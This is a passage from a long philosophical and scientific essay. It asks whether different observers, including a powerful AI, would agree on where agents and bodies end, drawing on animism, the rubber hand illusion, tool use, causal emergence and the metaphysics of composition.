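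The importance of expectations doesn't rule out a mechanism specific to agents, because a specialized detector could use expectations just as a general one would. In *Explaining agency detection within a domain-specific, culturally attuned model*, Sasaki and Cohen (2019) answer Andersen by proposing that agency detection is specialized but influenced by culture.

These disagreements shrink as the evidence improves, which matters more for the convergence claim. If the fog lifted, people with different expectations would agree that the forest was empty. Disagreements also disappear, though more slowly, when a mistake would be worse for one observer than for another. The rabbit, starting from a 1% chance of a fox, would stop running once it had evidence that was about ten times more likely if the cause was wind than if it was a fox.

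### Stones, monkeys and rivers

In many societies, people count some animals, plants, stones or rivers as persons, and would still do so if they saw them more clearly. Anthropologists call this animism. Nineteenth-century scholars generally treated it as a mistake, and Guthrie's theory similarly explains it as a long series of false alarms.

Nurit Bird-David disagreed in *"Animism" Revisited* (1999), which draws on her fieldwork with the Nayaka, hunter-gatherers in the forests of southern India. The Nayaka recognize beings called *devaru*, which she translates as "superpersons". A particular stone or elephant may be one while others that look just like it are not, depending on how it and the Nayaka have dealt with each other. On her account, the Nayaka come to treat a stone as a person by talking to it, sharing with it and paying attention to how it responds, rather than by first concluding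 that it is a person.

Philippe Descola lived with the Achuar of the upper Amazon. Achuar women treat the manioc in their gardens as children, and the men treat the monkeys they hunt as brothers-in-law. In *Beyond Nature and Culture* (2005), Descola describes animism as the view that humans and many other beings have similar inner lives but different bodies. He contrasts it with the view, common in the modern West, that all bodies obey the same physical laws but only humans have a full inner life. An Achuar hunter and a visiting zoologist could therefore agree on where a monkey's body begins and ends but disagree about whether the monkey is a person.

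On this reading, a claim that a monkey is a person is largely a claim about a relationship, and experiments on false detection are mostly irrelevant to it. If a woman calls her brother's wife her sister, a genetic test would not show that she is mistaken. The reply seems right about much of what animists say, but not all of it. Hunters may also believe that a spirit will withhold game from someone who mocks a dead animal, and that prediction can be false.

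Even where the reply succeeds, it does not support the convergence claim. If the hunter and the zoologist agree about every fact they could observe but differ over whom they owe consideration, more data will not make them agree. With rivers, observers can also disagree about how far the agent extends. A 2017 New Zealand law made the Whanganui River, which local Māori regard as an ancestor, a legal person that reaches from the mountains to the sea. An observer who studied only the water would have no obvious reason to exclude the rain that feeds it.

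### Does a chatbot have experiences?

People can talk to the same chatbots and still disagree about what, if anything, it is like to be one. In a survey of 123 people, *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) found that a majority thought AI could have subjective consciousness. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) concludes from a review of the research that most laypeople do not think current AI is sentient in any morally meaningful way, although they tend to rate its sentience above zero. These findings are compatible because many people think an AI could have experiences but don't think today's chatbots do.

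Philosophers are split too. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) cites a poll in which 39% of them accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI systems could be conscious, and 27% rejected or leaned against it. Most academic experts agreed that the systems of the time were not conscious.

A June 2026 poll of American voters, reported in The Lion's *Poll* (2026), found more agreement on a different question. Some 77% said people should always treat AI as a tool under human control, while 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Among people under 30, 21% favoured eligibility. But these answers concern how to respond to AI, and people with different beliefs about it may give the same answer. A voter who thinks chatbots feel nothing could choose "tool", and so could one who thinks they might suffer but that giving them rights would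 be too dangerous.

People usually learn about another person's experiences by asking, but asking works badly with AI. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* reports that an AI's explicit claim to be sentient has little effect on whether people believe it. This is reasonable, since developers can train a chatbot to claim feelings or to deny them. A settled theory is also unlikely to decide the matter soon, because theories of consciousness are multiplying instead of converging.

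People more readily grant AI systems abilities such as perception and problem-solving than feelings such as pleasure and pain. Participants in a 2007 study credited a social robot with about as much capacity for experience as a dead person. Observers may therefore agree that a system that plans and carries out a task is an agent, in the sense that agent-finding software tests for, but disagree about whether it can suffer. Anyone writing a rule to prevent suffering would need to answer the second question, which is harder.

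It would also need to determine where the chatbot ends. One trained network can hold many conversations at once, often as the same named character. Someone who thinks a chatbot can suffer might attribute the suffering to the network, the character or a single conversation. Only the last view implies that each new chat creates another individual for the rule to protect.

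## How the felt edge of one's own body moves

Experimenters can shift a person's sense of her own body within minutes, using a rubber hand or a mechanical grabber. They can do this even though a person, unlike a chatbot, seems well placed to report where she ends. The woman on the train can see her body, as the passengers opposite can, but she also feels touches on it and senses where her limbs are without looking, so she ought to have a settled boundary for herself if any observer does.

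### The rubber hand

In 1998 the psychologists Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen described the rubber hand illusion. Ten people each sat with their left arm behind a screen and looked at a life-sized rubber hand on the table. The experimenters stroked the rubber hand and the hidden real one with small paintbrushes, matching the timing as closely as they could. After ten minutes, the participants reported that they seemed to feel the brush they could see, not the one touching them. Eight of the ten described the rubber hand as their own without prompting.

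Botvinick and Cohen also measured where people felt their hidden hand to be. With their eyes closed, people slid their right index finger along the underside of the table until it seemed level with the left one. After matching strokes, the finger stopped on average 2.3 cm closer to the rubber hand than it had before the strokes. In a group that received slightly mismatched strokes, it stopped 1.3 cm further away. That group reported the illusion for 7% of the session, compared with 42% in the group that received matching strokes.

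Several changes weaken the illusion or abolish it:

- **Delay.** It becomes much rarer when the seen and felt touches are half a second apart.
- **Distance.** It fades as the hands move apart, and one experiment put the limit at 27.5 cm.
- **Posture and appearance.** *Scrambled body differentiates body part ownership from the full body illusion* reports that it fails if the experimenter turns the rubber hand by 90 degrees or replaces it with a wooden stick.

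The restriction on appearance may not be absolute. In *Explaining Away the Body*, Hohwy and Paton (2010) found that people already experiencing the illusion could feel touch on an object that was not a hand.

Stroking a rubber hand helps people feel that it is theirs, but may not be essential. In *Perception of Body Ownership Is Driven by Bayesian Sensory Inference*, Samad, Chung and Shams (2015) showed 63 people a rubber hand, and 73% agreed that it felt like theirs before anyone had stroked it. In a second experiment, an experimenter pretended to cut the rubber hand's finger with scissors. Participants' skin conductance, which rises with alarm, went up more than in people who saw the scissors aimed at empty space or at a rubber arm hanging from a distant shelf.

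### One source or two

Samad and colleagues explain the illusion as an inference about causes. The brain receives one signal about where a hand appears to be and another about where a hand feels to be. Either one hand produced both signals or two different objects did. The probability of a single source is

P = L₁p / [L₁p + L₂(1 − p)]

where p is the probability of a single source before the signals arrive, and L₁ and L₂ are how likely the signals would be with one source and with two. Signals that match in place and time make P larger.

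If the two signals certainly came from one source, the best estimate of its position would be a weighted average of them. Each sense's weight is proportional to 1 divided by the square of its typical error. Suppose vision is typically wrong by 1 cm and felt position by 3 cm. Vision's weight is then (1/1²) / (1/1² + 1/3²) = 0.9. With the hands 15 cm apart, the real hand should seem to shift 13.5 cm towards the rubber one, and the rubber hand should seem to shift 1.5 cm towards the real one.

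Fuchs, Riemer and colleagues (2016), in *Perceptual drifts of real and artificial limbs in the rubber hand illusion*, found that both hands seem to move towards each other. But the real hand's apparent shift is usually much smaller than 13.5 cm. Botvinick and Cohen measured an average of 2.3 cm. A neural network model in *From statistical regularities in multisensory inputs to peripersonal space representation and body ownership* produces a shift of at most about 40% of the gap, which would be 6 cm here. The model's result agrees with measurements from a related illusion, in which people feel touch in empty space.

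Uncertainty about whether there is one source or two could explain why the shift is so small. The felt position would move 13.5 cm if there were one source and not at all if there were two. If the brain averages these possibilities according to their probabilities, the shift is P × 13.5 cm, where P is the probability of one source. A shift of 6 cm corresponds to a P of 0.44, and a shift of 2.3 cm to a P of 0.17.

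These probabilities come from the shifts themselves, so they do not test the theory. Calculating P from the signals instead gives predictions that fit the evidence less well. With the errors above, sight and feeling would typically disagree by about 3 cm about the position of a single hand, and a gap of 15 cm would be extremely unlikely. If one source and two were equally likely to begin with, and two separate hands could lie anywhere along a metre of table, the gap alone would put the odds of a single source at about 1 to 6,000. If each matching stroke is 20 times as likely with one source as with two, three matches bring the odds to 4 to 3 and the predicted shift to nearly 8 cm. A fourth brings the shift to 13 cm, and after ten minutes of stroking it should be almost complete. Either the brain treats repeated strokes as much weaker evidence than this, or averaging does not fully explain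 the shift.

*Multisensory Soup with Bayesian Croutons* (2026) objects that modellers can always add another prior expectation when a prediction fails. It also calls the account circular, because the model assumes that whatever a person feels from the inside is her own body. The second objection seems right if the aim is to explain why a hand feels like one's own at all. It matters less for where the boundary runs, because the model can still predict which visible object a person will identify with the hand she feels.

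Chancel, Ehrsson and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-based inference of a common cause for body ownership*, tested the theory on individual judgments. Robots tapped the real and rubber hands simultaneously or up to 500 ms apart, and 15 people reported whether the rubber hand felt like theirs. They said yes on 94% of trials when the taps were simultaneous and about 20% when they were 500 ms apart.

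People answered yes more often on trials where augmented-reality glasses added visual noise. When the tap on the rubber hand came 500 ms late, yes answers rose from 10% with a clear view to 29% with the most noise. The theory predicts this, because someone who sees poorly has less reason to take a mismatch as a sign of two hands. A rival model, in which people tolerate the same delay however noisy the view, fitted worse, though only slightly on one measure (0.60 against 0.62). Chancel and colleagues concede that people might have learned a separate tolerance for each level of noise, but think this unlikely because participants got no feedback on their answers.

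Some evidence suggests that monkeys make a similar inference. Fang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical inference of body representation in the macaque brain*, showed monkeys a displaced image of an arm and found that signals in the premotor cortex, which helps to plan movement, reflected the strength of the illusion that the arm was their own. The monkeys could not report the illusion, so the researchers inferred it from errors in reaching.

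People who learned about their bodies without sight may not experience the illusion. Petkova, Zetterberg and Ehrsson (2012), in *Rubber Hands Feel Touch, but Not in Blind Individuals*, tested a version that relies only on touch. Each participant's left index finger touched a rubber hand while an experimenter touched the participant's right hand at the same time. Twelve blindfolded sighted people had a strong illusion of touching their own hand, but ten people blind or severely visually impaired from birth did not.

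### Suggestion and expectation

Someone who sees a rubber hand being stroked with a brush can easily guess what she is supposed to feel. In *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia and the rubber hand illusion*, Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020) argue that such expectations can produce the experience itself, much as hypnotic suggestions can. They found that people who responded more to hypnotic suggestion also reported stronger effects in the rubber hand experiment.

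Ehrsson and colleagues replied in *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion* (2022) that a better measure of the illusion is the difference between each person's ratings with matching and mismatched strokes. Among people given no instructions about what to expect, they found no evidence that suggestibility predicted this difference. Lush and colleagues had told other participants to expect a stronger illusion with one kind of stroking or the other, but these instructions did not have the predicted effect.

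The two sides' findings are compatible. Suppose a suggestible person rates the illusion at +2 with matching strokes and 0 with mismatched ones, while a less suggestible person rates it at 0 and −2. Suggestibility then predicts how high the ratings are, but matching the strokes raises them by 2 points for both people. Replying to Ehrsson's group, Lush and Seth (2022) maintain that suggestion probably drives the reports at least in part. *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion* objects that participants in the disputed study averaged only 1.6 out of 5 for suggestibility, so most were unlikely to hallucinate vividly.

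Suggestion alone does not easily explain Chancel and colleagues' results, because participants would have had to guess that a worse view should make the illusion more common. The 73% who said the rubber hand felt like theirs before any stroking provide weaker evidence, because they were responding to the statement "I feel like the rubber hand is my hand" and had no mismatched strokes for comparison.

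### Tools

A tool might become part of the felt body without any trick. In *Coding of modified body schema during tool use by macaque postcentral neurones* (1996), Iriki, Tanaka and Iwamura trained monkeys to pull in distant food with a rake and recorded from brain cells that responded both to touch on the hand and to things seen near it. While a monkey used the rake, the region in which visible objects activated these cells grew to cover the whole rake or all the space the monkey could reach with it. *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture in the human genus* reports that the expansion faded when the monkey went back to using its hand.

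Iriki and colleagues concluded that the monkeys had added the rake to their body schema, the representation of the body that the brain uses to control movement. *Tool-use*, a later review, suggests instead that the cells represented the space within reach. In that case, the rake would have extended the monkey's reach while the boundary of its body stayed at its hand.

In *Tool-use induces morphological updating of the body schema* (2009), Cardinali, Frassinetti and colleagues had people use a 40 cm mechanical grabber to pick up an object that was already within arm's reach. Afterwards, participants' bare-handed reaches were slower and peaked at a lower speed, but they gripped the object as before. They also pointed more slowly, although they had not practised pointing with the tool. A wrist weight as heavy as the grabber had no such effect, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation.

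In the most direct test, 12 blindfolded people pointed with their left hand to where they felt touches on their right arm. After using a grabber, they pointed to spots farther apart for touches on the elbow and middle fingertip, as if the arm had grown longer.

Another explanation is that tools only draw attention to their tips. Saneyoshi, Takayama and Michimata (2023), in *Tool use moves the peri-personal space*, found that people were better at detecting visual targets near their hand, but lost this advantage when they held a tool shaped like a hockey stick. After practice, they gained an advantage near its tip but did not regain the one near the hand. If the tool had simply extended the body, one might expect an advantage in both places.

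Attention to the tool's tip does not easily explain why blindfolded people felt that their arm was longer after they had put the tool away. The neuroscientist Michael Arbib raised two other doubts in The Scientist's *Tool use alters brain's map of body*. People may have reached more slowly because they were less confident, and the pointing task may have revealed a change in their sense of space, not of their body. Cardinali answered that the participants had used the grabber well from the start. That weakens the point about confidence but does not settle whether their sense of space or of their body had changed.

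If a tool can join the body schema, it may do so only during use. *The Embodiment of Objects*, a review, concludes that the space people treat as near the body expands when they use a tool actively and effectively for a goal, and reports that passively holding one does not have the same effects. If the woman on the train used a walking stick, it might count as part of her while she crossed the platform but not after she sat down. A rule that followed her body schema would then leave the stick unprotected for the whole journey.

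### After an amputation

The brain's map of the body may change less than these experiments suggest. In the part of the cortex that handles touch, each part of the body has its own area, and the hand's area is next to the face's. According to *Brain (re)organisation following amputation*, when monkeys lost all sensation from an arm, the hand's area began to respond to touches on the lower face. *Hand-to-Face Remapping But No Differences in Temporal Discrimination Observed on the Intact Hand Following Unilateral Upper Limb Amputation* reports that brushing the face produced sensations in the missing hand in 42.1% of the arm amputees tested. These findings made it look as if the face had taken over the hand's area.

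Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, scanned three adults before they lost an arm and for up to five years afterwards, and found that the missing hand was still represented in its usual part of the brain. The sample is small, but comparing each person with their own earlier scans avoids having to guess what their map looked like before surgery.

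The older findings do not necessarily contradict this. Signals from the face may always have reached the hand's area, and losing the hand may only have made them easier to detect. In the monkeys, touching the face also produced much weaker activity in the hand's area than in the face's own. The hand's map could therefore survive even though touching the face activates part of it.

A stable map does not give a person a single felt boundary, because the other measures can change while the map stays the same, and they can change independently of each other. Rohde, Di Luca and Ernst (2011), in *The Rubber Hand Illusion*, found that the felt position of the hand and the feeling of owning the rubber hand do not always change together. *Dissociation of proprioceptive drift and feelings of ownership in the somatic rubber hand illusion* (2021) reports that, in a touch-only version of the illusion,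 five minutes of stimulation shifted the felt position more than 30 seconds did but did not increase the feeling of ownership. Position and ownership are also different kinds of judgment, since someone can be wrong about where her hand is without being wrong about whether it belongs to her.

The rubber hand illusion depends on hiding the real hand, and Samad and colleagues repeatedly told participants to keep still. Someone who could move her fingers and see both her real hand and the rubber one would soon have good evidence that the rubber one was not hers. The illusion therefore does not show that people are usually unsure where their bodies end.

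However, better evidence does not always correct a person's feeling of where their body ends. Some amputees still feel a missing hand even though they can see that it is gone. If a nurse sets a tray down where such a patient feels her fingers, both of them know that the tray has not touched her.

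## How boundaries depend on scale, sensors and goals

A nurse and an amputee can agree that a hand is missing because both can see that it is gone. Observers with less in common might agree less easily. Nearly all the infants, chicks, adults and image networks in the experiments so far dealt with things of roughly everyday size, and most relied on visible light. Perhaps observers converge on boundaries only if they observe things at the same scale, with similar senses and for similar purposes. That would seriously limit the convergence claim, because a powerful machine might share none of these with people.

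Suppose the woman on the train has caught flu and also needs an operation. A surgeon regards her liver and gallbladder as separate things, and her skin as something to cut through. The virus attaches to individual cells in her airways, and her outer boundary makes no difference to it. Natural selection, rather than learning, has fitted its lineage to the surfaces of those cells. An epidemiologist counts her as one case but may care more about her household, because people who live together infect each other. A satellite whose pixels each cover ten metres by ten cannot detect her, because from above she fills about a thousandth of a pixel.

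These observers' views are compatible. The epidemiologist knows that the woman has a liver, and the surgeon knows that she has a household. But if each had to protect "the thing that is there", they would protect different things.

### Whether one scale is best

One reply is that some scale is objectively the right one. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, offers a way to find it, called effective information. An experimenter puts a system into each of its possible states equally often and sees what state comes next. Effective information is the mutual information between the two:

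EI = I(state the experimenter sets; next state)

Take a system with four states, a, b, c and d. From a, b or c, it moves at random to one of those three. From d, it stays at d. If the experimenter picks the starting state at random, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Learning that the system started at d removes all of that uncertainty. Learning that it started at a, b or c, which happens three times in four, leaves log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

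Merging a, b and c into a single state leaves the system with two states, each of which always leads to itself, so its effective information rises to 1 bit. Hoel calls such an increase causal emergence. The coarse description has fewer states, which lowers the maximum possible effective information, but it loses none to random movement.

Hoel proposed searching all possible groupings for the one with the highest effective information. The result would depend on how the system behaves, not on who observes it. In Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017), he described causal emergence as a way of claiming that "your agent description is really real".

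However, the extra 0.19 bits comes from a change in the experiment. The experimenter sets the system to d a quarter of the time when it has four states, but half the time when it has two. If she uses a quarter for both, both systems have 0.81 bits. If she uses a half for both, dividing the other half equally among a, b and c in the four-state system, both have 1 bit. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) acknowledges that all the measures it compares require someone to choose how often to make each intervention, and *A Law of Emergence* (2025) warns that a badly chosen probe might reveal more about itself than about the system.

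Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, defends using different frequencies at different scales. Otherwise, he argues, measuring how strongly a light switch controls a bulb would mean accounting for the number of atoms in each. He also introduces a new measure that can favour the coarse scale even if the frequencies stay the same. One version divides the information by the maximum possible for that number of states. In the example, 0.81 bits is 41% of the maximum for four states and 81% of the maximum for two. The coarse scale scores higher largely because it is easier to predict which of two states will come next than which of four.

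The original measure can also merge states that behave differently. In another of Hoel's examples, seven states differ in what they lead to, but the search combines them because doing so raises the score from 0.81 bits to 1 bit. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) reports that critics thought this way of choosing a scale let distortions in the model obscure the system it describes. Later versions also require the coarse states to predict the fine ones to an accuracy that someone has to choose.

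Others doubt that anything new emerges. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, found nothing in Hoel's argument that an orthodox reductionist would dispute. Hoel replied in *A primer on causal emergence* that Aaronson had misunderstood the theory. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, points out that anyone who intervenes on a coarse state also intervenes on the fine states that make it up. He concludes that the coarse scale gives better explanations but adds no causal power. He seems right, but the convergence claim would still hold, since it requires only that observers find the same scale.

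The claim that there is one best scale has held up less well. In 2025 Hoel himself criticized the first version for identifying only one scale, since a computer works as circuitry, as machine code and as an operating system. His new method starts from the finest description, merges states step by step and records how much each step adds to the score. In one system with eight states, the score rises from 0.66 to 1 as four interchangeable states merge, and further merging adds nothing. Several scales can contribute to the same system, so the woman's cells, her body and her household might all count as causally relevant under this method.

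### A proposed link between scale and blankets

The best scale would matter more to safety if it were also where agents' boundaries form. An unsigned working draft, *Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), claims that it is, at least for systems shaped by selection. The procedure it proposes first finds the scale with the most effective information. At that scale, it then works out which parts send information to which others, and treats clusters with strong internal links and weak external ones as agents. The argument is that selection favours systems that control their own future, and that such systems need parts that predict one another and a boundary that lets little through. The draft defines the causal power of a system A as the share of the future that it determines:

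CP(A) = I(Future; A) / H(Future)

The formula does not measure control, since a barometer carries information about tomorrow's weather without determining any of it. If "Future" means the future of the whole world, adding more to A never lowers the score, so the woman and her seat together would score at least as high as the woman alone. As with Critch's measure, requiring a boundary that lets little through does not exclude the largest systems.

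The draft also assumes a single best scale, although selection acts at several. A tumour grows because selection among cells favours those that multiply at the body's expense, while selection among animals favours bodies that suppress such cells. The draft doesn't yet offer a proof or an experiment, but its idea might still be right for some systems, and researchers could test it on simulated organisms whose boundaries they already know.

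### What an observer wants to predict

Two observers at the same scale may still have different goals. In "Real Patterns" (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a pattern is real if it gives a shorter description of the data than a point-by-point list, a test that more than one pattern can pass.

Suppose a strip of 1,000 black and white dots takes 1,000 bits to list. Jones describes it as regular bars, which takes 20 bits, but 10% of the dots don't fit. Correcting them takes about 469 bits, for a total of about 489. Brown uses a more complicated pattern that takes 203 bits and gets 5% of the dots wrong. Correcting those takes about 286 bits, so the total is again about 489. Dennett allowed that two such observers could each rightly keep their own pattern, and that both could make money by betting on the next dot. Jones's pattern would suit someone with little memory, and Brown's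 would suit someone who loses a lot on each wrong bet.

Dewhurst reads causal emergence as a way of finding real patterns. He uses a definition by the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross, which requires a real pattern to support predictions from at least one physically possible perspective. This requirement is weak, because a pattern can meet it without being detectable from other perspectives. The woman is therefore a real pattern even though the satellite misses her.

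Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, measures how well a summary serves a purpose. One answers a set of questions using only the summary, assuming as little as possible about everything it leaves out, and compares the results with the true answers. The average difference, weighted by how often each question comes up, is the summary's "leakiness". Suppose the summary of a passenger is "one adult, 60 kg", and one adult in ten is allergic to penicillin. The summary answers a lift engineer's question about her weight perfectly. A doctor who asks about the allergy gets a probability of 10% whether or not she has it, which leaks 3.3 bits if she does and 0.15 bits if she doesn't. The engineer and the doctor therefore have reason to keep different summaries of the same passenger.

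Millidge also argues, though only intuitively, that some abstractions are useful for many different questions. A person's body is a good candidate. The lift engineer, the doctor and a ticket inspector have different goals, but all three need to know how many people there are and where each of them is. This shared need is a better reason to expect observers to agree on bodies than any claim that bodies exist at the one true scale.

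### Perception tuned to survival

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman thinks evolution gives observers little reason to see the world as it is. His interface theory of perception compares what people see to the icons on a computer screen, which help users get things done by hiding the circuits. In *Eigenforms, Interfaces and Holographic Encoding*, Fields, Hoffman and colleagues apply the theory to objects. They hold that perceived objects encode how actions affect an organism's fitness rather than the structure of the world.

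Suppose an animal drinks from pools with four levels of salt, and only the middle two levels are safe. It sees each pool as one of two colours. If the colours separate the two saltier levels from the two fresher ones, each colour includes a safe level and a dangerous one. If they separate safe levels from dangerous ones, the animal can always tell which pools are safe, but it can't tell the freshest pools from the saltiest. Selection would favour the second kind of vision, although it hides the order of the salt levels. A species with different needs would group the pools differently.

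As Fields and colleagues acknowledge, most researchers still assume that perception is at least roughly accurate. One objection to the theory is that animals have many needs. An animal that sometimes lacked salt and sometimes had too much would do better to see which pools were saltier, because that would help in both conditions. Another objection is that the theory undermines itself, since biologists learned about evolution by looking at animals and fossils. A defender could answer that the argument needs only the mathematics of selection. The objection about many needs is more damaging, particularly for boundaries. Predators, prey and parents all have reason to track a body as one thing, because whatever they want from it, its parts arrive together.

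Fields and colleagues also claim that if Alice and Bob exchange signals, a theorist can move the line between them without changing anything the pair does, and neither Alice nor Bob can observe where the line is. The pair's overall behaviour does stay the same, but some lines leak more than others. For example, a line around the coin-reading device leaks more if it leaves out the sensor. A third party who could see both Alice and Bob might therefore have good reason to prefer one line.

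### An observer who can simulate the brain

Lakin's claim that a person's boundary "falls apart" for someone who can simulate her brain combines two changes. The first is that she becomes predictable. Suppose another passenger thinks the woman is equally likely to leave by the front door or the rear one. He has 1 bit of uncertainty about her choice, and he treats her as someone whose decision he has to wait for. A machine that can accurately simulate her can predict her choice with almost no uncertainty.

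The second change affects how the machine could find her boundary. An observer certain of everything would measure no leakage across her skin or across a line through the middle of her head, so it could not use leakage to pick out her skin as the boundary. Her skin would still be a good boundary for other observers.

A brain scan alone is not enough to predict which door the woman will use, because her choice also depends on what she will see and hear on the way there. Her eyes and ears therefore remain useful in the machine's model, as the places where information from the rest of the world enters the simulation. Her boundary would disappear from the model only if the machine could also predict her surroundings, and small errors in predicting either her or her surroundings would add up over time.

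In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad suggests using boundaries to identify the people in a world and then treating them as players in a cooperative game. The machine would do this even if it could model their insides well enough that treating them as "NPCs", the software-controlled characters in a video game, would be more natural. He adds that he hasn't thought much about the idea. The rule may well be sensible, but at this point it stops relying on convergence, because the designers would be telling the machine to use a distinction that its model no longer needed.

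### Choices that physics does not make

*An Ontology of Representations* (2026) argues that even the standard example of a natural abstraction, a gas summarized by a few numbers, depends on choices that physics does not determine. One is how to coarse-grain, which means treating many detailed states as one. To calculate a gas's entropy, a physicist counts the particle arrangements that fit what she knows. Positions vary continuously, so she must first divide space into cells, and nothing in the physics fixes their size.

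Observers who choose cells of different sizes can still agree on how entropy changes, which is usually what they need. A particle somewhere along a line one metre long has an entropy of 6.6 bits with one-centimetre cells and 10 bits with one-millimetre cells, but confining it to half the line lowers the entropy by 1 bit in both cases.

The choice of what to record makes a larger difference. When equal amounts of two gases mix, an observer who can tell them apart becomes more uncertain about which kind is where, by 1 bit per molecule, while an observer whose instruments cannot distinguish them sees no change. Both descriptions are correct given each observer's sensors.

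The essay also argues that theories for different scales do not always join smoothly. Treating light as rays works for large lenses and treating it as waves works for tiny gaps, but explaining the bright fringes that form where light focuses requires elements of both. A machine that learned only from data at another scale might therefore have concepts that don't translate into ours. However, the essay allows that strong convergence may hold across many of the scales that matter to people, which include the scale of a human body.

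One reply is that observers could share a family of nested boundaries, one for each scale, as the outline of a head fits inside the outline of a person. The surgeon and the epidemiologist will draw much the same lines if told whether to look for cells, organs or people. Hoel's newer theory fits this view because it describes each scale as one slice of a larger object. Natural latents could also help if two observers first agreed on how to divide the scene at each scale.

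Scale alone would not always identify the boundary, because different groups of the same size can overlap. In a system with four states, one observer could start by merging a with b, and another by merging b with c. No series of further merges leads from one grouping to the other, and Hoel says that his method cannot yet combine such paths. The woman likewise shares a flat with her sister and an office with a colleague. An epidemiologist who quarantines homes would group her with her sister, and one who closes offices would group her with her colleague. Instructing a machine to protect pairs of people would not specify which pair she belonged to.

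## Whether nature itself has privileged boundaries

If nature determined which collections of things make up a larger thing, observers with different senses and goals would have the same fact to discover, and they would need fewer instructions about scale and purpose. Perhaps a woman's cells really make up one thing, while her body and half of her seat together are only a collection.

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen asked when several things compose one thing, and called this the special composition question. On his definition, some things compose an object if they are all parts of it, no two of them overlap, and every part of it overlaps at least one of them. He suggests putting the question practically, by imagining what an omnipotent being would have to do to some things to make them compose another. The things could be bricks, quarks or stars, and "make them into a whole" doesn't count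 as an answer.

### Always, never, or sometimes

The same argument is the main one for both "always" and "never". Suppose someone slowly pushes a hammer head onto a handle. If the two compose a hammer at the end but not at the start, there must be either an exact moment when the hammer comes into existence or a period when it is unclear whether the hammer exists. An exact moment seems arbitrary, because moving the head a thousandth of a millimetre shouldn't be enough to create an object. But an unclear period seems impossible, because it would then be unclear whether there were two things on the workbench or three, and a logician can write "there are exactly three things" without using a vague word.

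The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* (2011) sets out this argument and describes one reply. According to the reply, an object exists in the place of the head and handle all along, and it is unclear only whether they compose it. This keeps the number of objects fixed, but it adds an object that nobody would ordinarily recognize.

David Lewis defended the view that composition always occurs, meaning that any objects together make up a further object. His example is the "trout-turkey", made up of the front half of a trout and the back half of a turkey. On this view, three particles give seven objects (the particles themselves, three pairs and the trio), and ten give 1,023. If composition never occurs, there are particles arranged in the form of a woman but no woman.

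Van Inwagen's own answer is that things compose something only when their activity constitutes a life. He accepts it partly because it allows for his own existence as a physical thing. A drawback is that it implies there are apple trees but no apples. Dying is also gradual, so the argument about the hammer seems to apply to organisms too. Another hard case is suspended animation, the subject of Skowronski's *Cryptobiosis and Composition*. A tardigrade, a tiny animal that can survive drying out, shows hardly any activity while it is dry, so on his view it may stop existing until it is rehydrated.

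The ordinary view is that composition occurs roughly when people think it does. Korman defends a version of this view in *Objects*, where there are dogs and tree trunks but no "trogs", each composed of a dog and a tree trunk. The view fits what seems obvious, but its main weakness is that it looks arbitrary. An "incar", for example, is just like a car in a garage, except that it shrinks as the car backs out and no longer exists once the car has left. It is hard to say why the world should contain cars but not incars. Similarly, an "in-passenger" would be just like a woman on a train but would cease to exist when she stepped onto the platform, so a machine that protected only in-passengers would stop protecting her at her station.

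The table shows what each answer implies about her.

| When do things compose something? | The woman | Her phone | The woman and her phone as one thing | The woman and half her seat as one thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Exists | Exists | Exists | Exists |
| Never | Does not exist | Does not exist | Does not exist | Does not exist |
| Only in a life | Exists | Does not exist | Does not exist | Does not exist |
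| When people ordinarily think so | Exists | Exists | Does not exist | Does not exist |

Only van Inwagen's answer makes an organism's boundary special, and it also recognizes many boundaries inside the woman's skin, since each of her cells presumably has a life too. The ordinary view rules out the half seat but gives her outline no priority over her phone's. People who deny all composition could still protect particles arranged in the form of a woman, but they would have to choose which arrangements to protect.

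### Joints in nature and lines on maps

Lewis gave some of the objects he believed in a higher status than others. In 1983 he argued that there is a property for every possible collection of things, so any two things share infinitely many properties, most of which do not make them alike. A few properties are natural, meaning that things that share them resemble each other. Mass and electric charge are standard examples of perfectly natural ones. For other properties, the shorter the definition in terms of perfectly natural properties, the more natural the property is. Being green, for example, is more natural than being "green if someone sees it before 2030 and blue otherwise".

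Lewis soon applied the idea to objects too, and held that only a few have boundaries that follow real similarities and differences in the world. On this view, the woman's skin, where tissue meets air, is a more natural boundary than a line through the middle of her seat. The view may also help answer Quine, if a rabbit is a more natural referent for "gavagai" than a rabbit stage. But a definition in terms of mass and charge would be far longer for "human body" than for "electron". By that measure electrons are more natural, so a machine that protected the most natural things first would protect them before human bodies.

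In 2011, Theodore Sider extended naturalness from properties to structure in general, including whatever the words "there is" express. People could use those words in several senses, one of which might fit the world's structure best. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Reference Magnetism*, he proposes replacing an ordinary expression with a new one, which philosophers stipulate has the best-fitting meaning, and then asking the question again in the new terms. The woman's friends could then truly say that there is a woman in the seat even if that sentence were false in Sider's improved language. Sider has argued that composition never occurs, so on his view the world's structure doesn't favour her boundary.

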